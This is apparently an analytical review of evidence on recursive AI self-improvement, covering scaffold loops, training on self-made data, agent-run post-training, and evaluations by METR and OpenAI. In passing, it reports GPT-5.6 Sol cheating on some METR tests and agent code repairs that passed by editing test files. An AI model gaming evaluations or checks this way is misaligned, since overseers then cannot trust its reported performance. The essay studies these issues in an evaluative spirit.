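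These claims concern the third premise. The contrast between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 doesn't support them, since it concerns only the first premise. A larger AI workforce doesn't settle the fourth premise either. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, more AI participation in research does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement.

### What the sceptics deny

Part of the disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes three uses of the term in a research note. Some people apply it to any feedback from models to better models, which means any k above zero. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. A third group means improvement without people, whatever the value of k. A fully automated laboratory could still run into diminishing returns and slow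 down.

Zelikman and colleagues wrote that STOP is not full recursive self-improvement because the language model stays unchanged. They also did not believe that STOP's scaffolds were better than those experts write by hand, which would limit what such scaffolds could add to AI research. But they thought a future version could close the loop by retraining the model, as companies let customers fine-tune their models.

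Wu, Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the whole field in their September 2026 survey. They find that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that existing studies do not establish "reliably accelerating self-improvement". This is partly because the necessary tests are missing. Among 26 studies that claimed a better improver, Chen and colleagues found only four that compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with the same budget. To show compounding, a study would have to make that comparison several times and find that the later improver's advantage grew each time.

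Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, objects to the larger claim. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, he notes that self-improving programs have existed for decades. He argues that a system can't improve itself recursively unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in real settings.

This is stricter than the argument requires, because k can be above zero while people still make the chips and run the tests. But hardware could keep k from staying high. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability C depends on algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T as follows:

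C = min(A, T) × T

With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 then adds nothing without more compute. Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a sharp cutoff, but past algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs, so some evidence supports the concern.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, accepts that feedback exists but doubts that it is large. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, he says that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, but that attempts to have models train better models have brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* also argues that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff. In the toy model, both positions correspond to a k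 between 0 and 1.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, replies in the same newspaper article that companies are now much closer to the bigger leaps. He adds that progress speeds up as AI does more of the work, because AI works much faster than people. Faster work shortens each round, but it raises k only if it also produces more progress per round. At k = 0.5, one outside unit yields two units in total whether the returns take ten years or ten weeks. The shorter time could still matter a great deal to anyone who has to respond to the progress.

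Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that recent gains are concentrated in tasks such as coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers during training. Progress on these tasks does not necessarily bring the other abilities that research requires. He cites an experiment in which agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers. The agents could do the engineering but did not choose good hypotheses or recognise when an approach had failed. He also argues that a closed loop needs varied input, because many copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas.

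The first part of this objection is weaker than it looks, because acceleration in the model of Cunningham and colleagues requires only the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms. AI research could speed up while medicine and law changed little. Salvaggio's research example is more damaging, because choosing hypotheses is part of improving algorithms. If models can't learn to do it, human judgement will limit k. Two of the economists write in the METR note that they find the evidence for such bottlenecks less than overwhelming and can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

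### A trend from two or three models

Even the first premise initially rested on very little data. If capability had no effect on the outcome, the most capable of three models would still come first one time in three. Six models would finish in exact order of capability by chance only once in 720 times, so results from a longer series of models would be far more convincing.

Defenders of this argument can now cite many more results than STOP's. MetaRSI helps their case most, because its gains with six frontier models suggest that loops still work with the strongest models. But those gains did not rise with the models' starting scores, and the gains for Lin and colleagues' six targets did not follow the targets' strength either. The results support the claim that strong models can benefit from loops, but not the claim that each stronger model benefits more.

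### Models that absorb their scaffolds

If better models do without prompting what earlier models need scaffolds to do, the gain from self-improvement loops should shrink as models improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot fit this expectation.

Supporters can reply that absorption may be how the loop's gains feed back into the base model. Suppose a model scores 50% alone and 62% with its improved scaffold. The company trains a successor on the successful runs, and the successor scores 60% alone and 65% with a new scaffold. Loop gain has fallen from 12 points to 5, but the successor alone scores 10 points higher than the first model did.

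How much the loop contributed to the successor's 60% score depends on what the successor would have scored without those runs. If it would have scored 57%, the loop contributed three points. If it would have scored 60%, the loop contributed nothing, and other improvements in training made the old scaffold unnecessary. A rise or fall in loop gain therefore doesn't establish whether there is real feedback.

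### Growth above a benchmark's ceiling

Supporters of the argument can object that flat scores hide continuing growth in ability. A system might handle tasks of up to 2 hours in the first round, then 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours in the next four. On a benchmark whose longest task takes 8 hours, its score would stop rising after the third round, even though the length of task it can handle keeps doubling.

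But a benchmark at its ceiling provides no evidence of growth either. Scores without a fixed maximum are more informative, but gains still slowed in the 500-round searches in *Frontier-Eng*, where scores were not capped at 100%.

Comparing improvers, as Chen and colleagues ask, also avoids much of the problem, because both improvers can start from the same weak system, well below the ceiling. If the earlier improver needs 40 trials to raise that system's score from 30% to 60% and the later one needs 20, the later improver is better, even if the best existing system already scores 100%.

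## Whether the gains return to the next base model

A scaffold loop helps build the next base model only if someone turns its results into new weights. A model can train on the successful attempts it made with an improved scaffold, or an improved system can do some of the research that goes into its successor. Researchers have tried both approaches on small and medium-sized models, where they can measure each step. Frontier developers publish scores for how well their models do AI research, but much less about how far each model speeds up work on the next.

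### Moving a scaffold's gain into the weights

Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, tested whether a model can keep the benefit of a better scaffold without the scaffold. The task was to plan trips of several days, using tools to look up flights, hotels and distances. Another model, Kimi K3, rewrote the scaffolds of Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B over several rounds. The researchers then picked the best attempts that each small model had made with its improved scaffold, fewer than 100 per model, and trained the model to imitate them. These are the average scores on 72 new tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1:

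| Model | Original scaffold, untrained | Improved scaffold only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.164 | 0.297 | 0.290 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.323 | 0.442 | 0.454 | 0.449 |

For the 9B model, training replaced the scaffold. The improved scaffold added 0.119 to its score before training and nothing afterwards, since Tian and colleagues treat differences below about 0.035 as noise. The loop gain disappeared because the model had absorbed it. The 4B model absorbed only part of the gain, and the improved scaffold still added 0.089 after training. (The table shows the better of two training variants for each model, which slightly favours training.)

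As a check, the researchers also trained the model on attempts with shuffled answers. It then scored lower than the untrained model, so the content of the attempts mattered. This check can't show that the improved scaffold was necessary, because the model might have learned as much from its best attempts with the original scaffold.

Some scaffold gains did not transfer to the weights. On a set of web-browsing tasks, the improvement came from showing the model two pages of its history instead of one, and training on the resulting attempts added nothing. Training can teach a model a habit, such as not repeating the same call, but it can't let the model read a page that the scaffold doesn't show. Gains from new information, which most expanded the range of search tasks that models could solve, may therefore be the hardest to transfer to the next base model.

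### Alternating between training and scaffold search

A feedback loop would then improve the scaffold again around the trained model. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds such a loop. The model trains on its own answers, keeping only those that an automatic checker accepts. A proposer then searches for a scaffold that suits the updated model, and the cycle repeats.

The effect was clearest on competition mathematics with the very small model Qwen3.5-2B:

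| Method | Best test score |
|---|---|
| Scaffold search alone | 0.42% |
| Training alone | 15.42% |
| All the training first, then all the search | 15.63% |
| Alternating in short phases | 24.79% |

Scaffold search alone failed because 96% of the untrained model's answers were cut off at the length limit, and no edit to the scaffold could fix that. Training taught the model to write shorter answers, which allowed the search to improve the results. The first search after a short period of training used 4,608 attempts and raised the share of answers in the required format by 3.5 percentage points. With the untrained model, ten times as many attempts raised it by only 0.6 points.

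This is unusually direct evidence that a better model can make a scaffold loop stronger, because the models before and after the update differ only by a little training. It also looks like a threshold effect, since a model that can't finish its answers gains almost nothing from any scaffold. But finishing in time is a modest skill, and the scores are somewhat inflated because Kim and colleagues report each run's best point on the test questions.

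On search questions, scaffold edits helped from the start. They matched the best result of training alone with about 6% as many attempts by the small model, not counting the proposer's computation. Alternating between scaffold edits and training again beat one long phase of each, by 48.3% to 43.0%. However, from the third cycle onwards, the scaffold searches held back the model's ability to extract the right answer from a document it had found. Kim and colleagues attribute the weakness of long phases to over-optimization, in which a model trains for so long in one scaffold that it becomes too specialized for it, and the scaffold then changes.

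Fan and Huang (2026) propose the same cycle in *HELIX*, calling it "build-update-rebuild", but they did not train an updated model. They built 64 scaffolds by recombining parts of four existing agent programs and tested them with the model MiniMax-M2.7 on 100 coding tasks. The baseline solved 50 tasks and the best variant solved 52. On a further 55 software-repair tasks, the two tied, so the variant's small lead may have been luck.

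Fan and Huang's experiment also produced 438 training records, intended for a later update of the model. But passing the tests didn't make an attempt good training material. Of 411 successful repairs, only 205 changed production code alone and left no stray files behind. A model trained on the rest might learn to edit test files or leave stray files, so data from a loop needs more filtering than the loop's own score provides.

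### Training the model that proposes the changes

A model's weights can also store what it learns about improving scaffolds. In *Evo²*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer, Qwen3.8-27B, on the outcomes of its own edits. The model alternates between editing a scaffold and acting as a "reflector", which reads the results and recommends a revision, an idea borrowed from another branch of the search, or no further change. In both roles, its training reward is the change in task score that follows from its decision.

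Xu and colleagues then compared the trained model with the untrained one, using the same search procedure, starting scaffolds and target model for both.

| Test | Untrained proposer | Trained proposer | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot (programming) | 61.8 | 78.0 | 16.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 46.0 | 51.0 | 5.0 |
| LoCoMo (memory in long conversations) | 47.2 | 56.5 | 9.3 |
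| LongMemEval (memory, new to the loop) | 57.1 | 67.7 | 10.6 |

The Polyglot gain is large and unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). The SWE-bench gain is much less certain (p = 0.086), and the full method scored only 48.3% on that benchmark in the researchers' main comparison.

Evo² comes closer than most scaffold loops to returning gains to the next base model, because experience from earlier rounds changed the weights of the model that proposes later edits. Its trained proposer also ended up with a much better scaffold on Polyglot than the untrained one did, whereas in Hyperagents and AIDE², an improver with better code worked faster but did not clearly reach a higher final score. This may be because an improver's weights limit what it can find more than its code does, although the untrained proposer might have caught up in a longer search.

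The gains still return only partially, because the target model kept its old weights throughout and only the improver got better. Xu and colleagues also report no scores for successive generations of the proposer, so they haven't shown that each one helps train a better successor. Those scores would also show whether a second generation's gain is close to the first's 16 points or much smaller.

### Three rounds of self-made training data

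*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) does report successive rounds, but on a much narrower task. Qwen3-4B wrote short Lua programs and predicted what each would print. If at least one of four predictions for a program was wrong, the program joined a training pool along with the correct output, found by running it. The next model trained on the whole pool and then wrote the next batch of programs.

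Each round started from the original weights, so the model improved its successor only by choosing the data it would learn from. Schröder ran the loop four times with different random seeds and tested every model on 2,340 new programs. As a control, he had the original model write all the training programs. The table shows the average scores.

| Programs in the pool | Score with the loop | Gain in the round (points) | Gain per 100 new programs | Score if the original model writes all of them |
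|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | | | 8.3% |
| 300 | 8.7% | 0.4 | 0.1 | not tested |
| 900 | 13.8% | 5.0 | 0.8 | 12.4% |
| 2,100 | 16.7% | 2.9 | 0.2 | 14.6% |

The score doubled over three rounds, but most of the gain came from having more data. A control trained for a single round on 2,100 programs written by the original model reached 14.6%. The loop scored 2.1 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 4.6, so its advantage may be zero. The loop also used 57% more training steps than the control, not counting the work of writing and predicting programs.

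The control allows a rough estimate of the return fraction. More than half of the final pool came from a model that scored 5.5 points higher than the original. Using the improved models as authors raised the final score by 2.1 points, so each point of progress returned about 0.4 points. Given the uncertainty in the 2.1 points alone, the true fraction could be anywhere from about zero to 0.8. The feedback dies out when the fraction is below 1, and even the top of that range is.

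This estimate applies only to a loop in which a model selects data for one narrow skill. The gain per new program also fell between the second and third rounds, which is the opposite of accelerating progress. Schröder concludes that the loop is recursive in structure, but that he has not shown that the recursion helps or that improvement becomes more efficient.

The original model had the skill before training. When Schröder let it reason before answering, it solved at least 47.3% of the test, far more than the trained model did without reasoning. Training taught the model to immediately give some answers that it could already work out step by step.

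A loop can easily appear to improve a model because of how the test questions were chosen. Schröder's first test set contained only programs that the original model had failed on, which favoured any retrained model because the original could hardly do worse. The first round seemed to improve the score substantially on that set, but it gained almost nothing on the new test.

In another version of the loop, he trained an 8B model on a larger model's checked solutions. It solved 23 of 46 repository tasks on average, compared with 20 before the training, a difference that could be chance. In a separate test, two generations of a 27B model trained on its own experience did not beat the original. The second result is weak evidence on whether stronger models gain less, because the 27B model already answered nine in ten of the exam questions correctly and had little room to improve.

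### AI agents that run the training

An AI system can also contribute to another model by doing the work of the engineers who train it. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) had agents post-train a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model for a public reasoning competition. Post-training makes a broadly trained model good at particular kinds of work. In each round, eight agents changed the training data or code, launched the runs and wrote up the results. Another agent read their reports and decided what the next eight should try. People prepared the starting setup but did not intervene in the four rounds, which took several weeks.

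| Round | Internal test | Public leaderboard | Leaderboard gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 | |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.01 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the agents' model ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries. This strong result comes from a single campaign that Shi and colleagues have not repeated. They call the leaderboard score held-out, but the loop used that score after every round as the final test of what worked, so some of the gain may come from fitting the leaderboard.

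In round 3, the internal score rose by nine points but the leaderboard score rose by only one. The agents had improved the model on equation problems, one of its weak areas, in ways that did not help in the competition. The agent in charge then changed its instructions to ask for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score. Without the leaderboard, round 3 would have looked like the best round by far, and the loop would probably have continued in the wrong direction.

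The campaign shows that agents can do useful work on a training recipe, but the trained 30B model did not become one of the agents. Each round began from the same base model and setup, and only the search instructions carried over.

Shi and colleagues chose this design after an earlier version failed. In that version, specialized agents built on each other's intermediate results, and unintended variations accumulated along with the improvements. The same problem arises when each model helps to build the next, because each new model inherits the faults of earlier ones along with their gains.

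Agents do much worse when they have to produce a capable model from a base model. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports results from PostTrainBench, where agents post-train four small models. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the base models averaged 1.7%, and the versions agents trained averaged between 0% and 3.3%, depending on the agent. The developers' post-trained versions averaged 29.2%. Each model's score is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that the test has 30 problems and that the best agents' models solved about one problem each on average.

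The starting point could explain much of the contrast with the Nemotron campaign. Shi and colleagues gave their agents a working recipe that already scored 0.80, and the agents improved it by six points. Creating such a recipe may be harder than improving one. AIME is also only one of several tests in the benchmark, and a very hard one for models of this size.

OpenAI has shown a similar use of agents with its own models. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship, post-trained the smaller model Luna from a fairly underspecified prompt. The instructions covered tasks such as configuring the training, choosing processors and checking the run. OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work.

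Training a smaller model in the same family doesn't show that the gains return to the frontier, because the next flagship model benefits only if its developers use the time saved to improve it.

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is a more direct case. It uses language models to rewrite programs and an automatic evaluator to score them. The programs it rewrites include low-level code for AI hardware. Google DeepMind has reported that one of AlphaEvolve's improvements shortened the training of Gemini, the model family that AlphaEvolve runs on.

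Such a saving can add very little. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year, so saving 1% of the training computation would equal about three days of ordinary progress. Improving the same piece of code also can't keep producing such savings forever. And if an older Gemini model could have found the same improvement, the progress between the two models contributed nothing to it.

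### What developers measure

OpenAI tests its models' research ability with an internal index of recursive self-improvement. According to The Decoder, the tasks include debugging research systems, making training code more efficient, running machine-learning experiments and improving another model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

The index measures what a model can do when given a research task, not how much sooner the next model arrives or how much better it is. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for large training runs, a model that writes their code twice as fast won't halve the time to a new model. The 16.2 points also can't go into the formula of Cunningham and colleagues, because it uses the Epoch Capabilities Index and there is no fixed conversion between the two scales.

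OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the level OpenAI regards as a serious risk. This is consistent with the large rise in the index, since a score can rise quickly and still be below a threshold.

An outside evaluation by METR (2026) reached a compatible conclusion, that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. METR tried to estimate how long a task Sol can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, but the model cheated on some of the tests. Discarding those attempts left an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider this a robust measurement, and based its conclusion on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. OpenAI supplied those scores, so the conclusion is only partly independent.

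METR's conclusion is consistent with a wide range of values for the return fraction, because a model that can't run a laboratory alone may still make every researcher in it more productive.

### Looking for acceleration

If gains return strongly to the next base model, AI progress should speed up. Laboratories are in the best position to see this, but some of their evidence is not public. In May 2026, METR (2026) published an external review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

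The review does not show that acceleration had begun, because an argument can fail to establish that a risk is low even if the risk is low. But METR saw material that other readers can't check. This included some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of faster AI research and the questions from a survey of how Anthropic's staff use the models, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. For an earlier review, METR had also seen five passages redacted from the public version of the report.

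Outside observers have to rely on less direct signs, such as the pace of new releases. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and that Mythos, with much stronger hacking abilities, followed two months later. Todd thinks this could be the start of an acceleration driven by Anthropic, but that it's too early to tell.

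Even a confirmed acceleration would not be enough to determine the return fraction. A company that doubles its computing power and hires more researchers can speed up with no help from its models. A strong return can also fail to produce a visible acceleration for a while if the remaining research problems are getting harder. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate each link in the chain separately. METR's review gives no reason to raise or lower their rough figure of 0.6 times the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

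A controlled comparison would give a better estimate. Suppose a new model scores 10 points higher than the old one on some capability index. One team builds a successor with the new model's help and gains 12 points, while an equal team with the same budget uses the old model and gains 9. The 10-point improvement has then added 3 points to the next gain, so the return fraction is 0.3. Comparing the first team with one that had no AI help and gained 6 points would give 0.6, but this would also count help that the old model already provided.

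Developers are unlikely to build a flagship model twice to make this comparison, but it is feasible on a smaller scale. Shi and colleagues already start every round from the same base model and training setup. Rerunning their campaign with agents from successive model generations would show whether better models train better models. Each generation would need several campaigns, because the gains per round were only one or two points. The final scores would have to come from problems that the agents had never used to choose a recipe.
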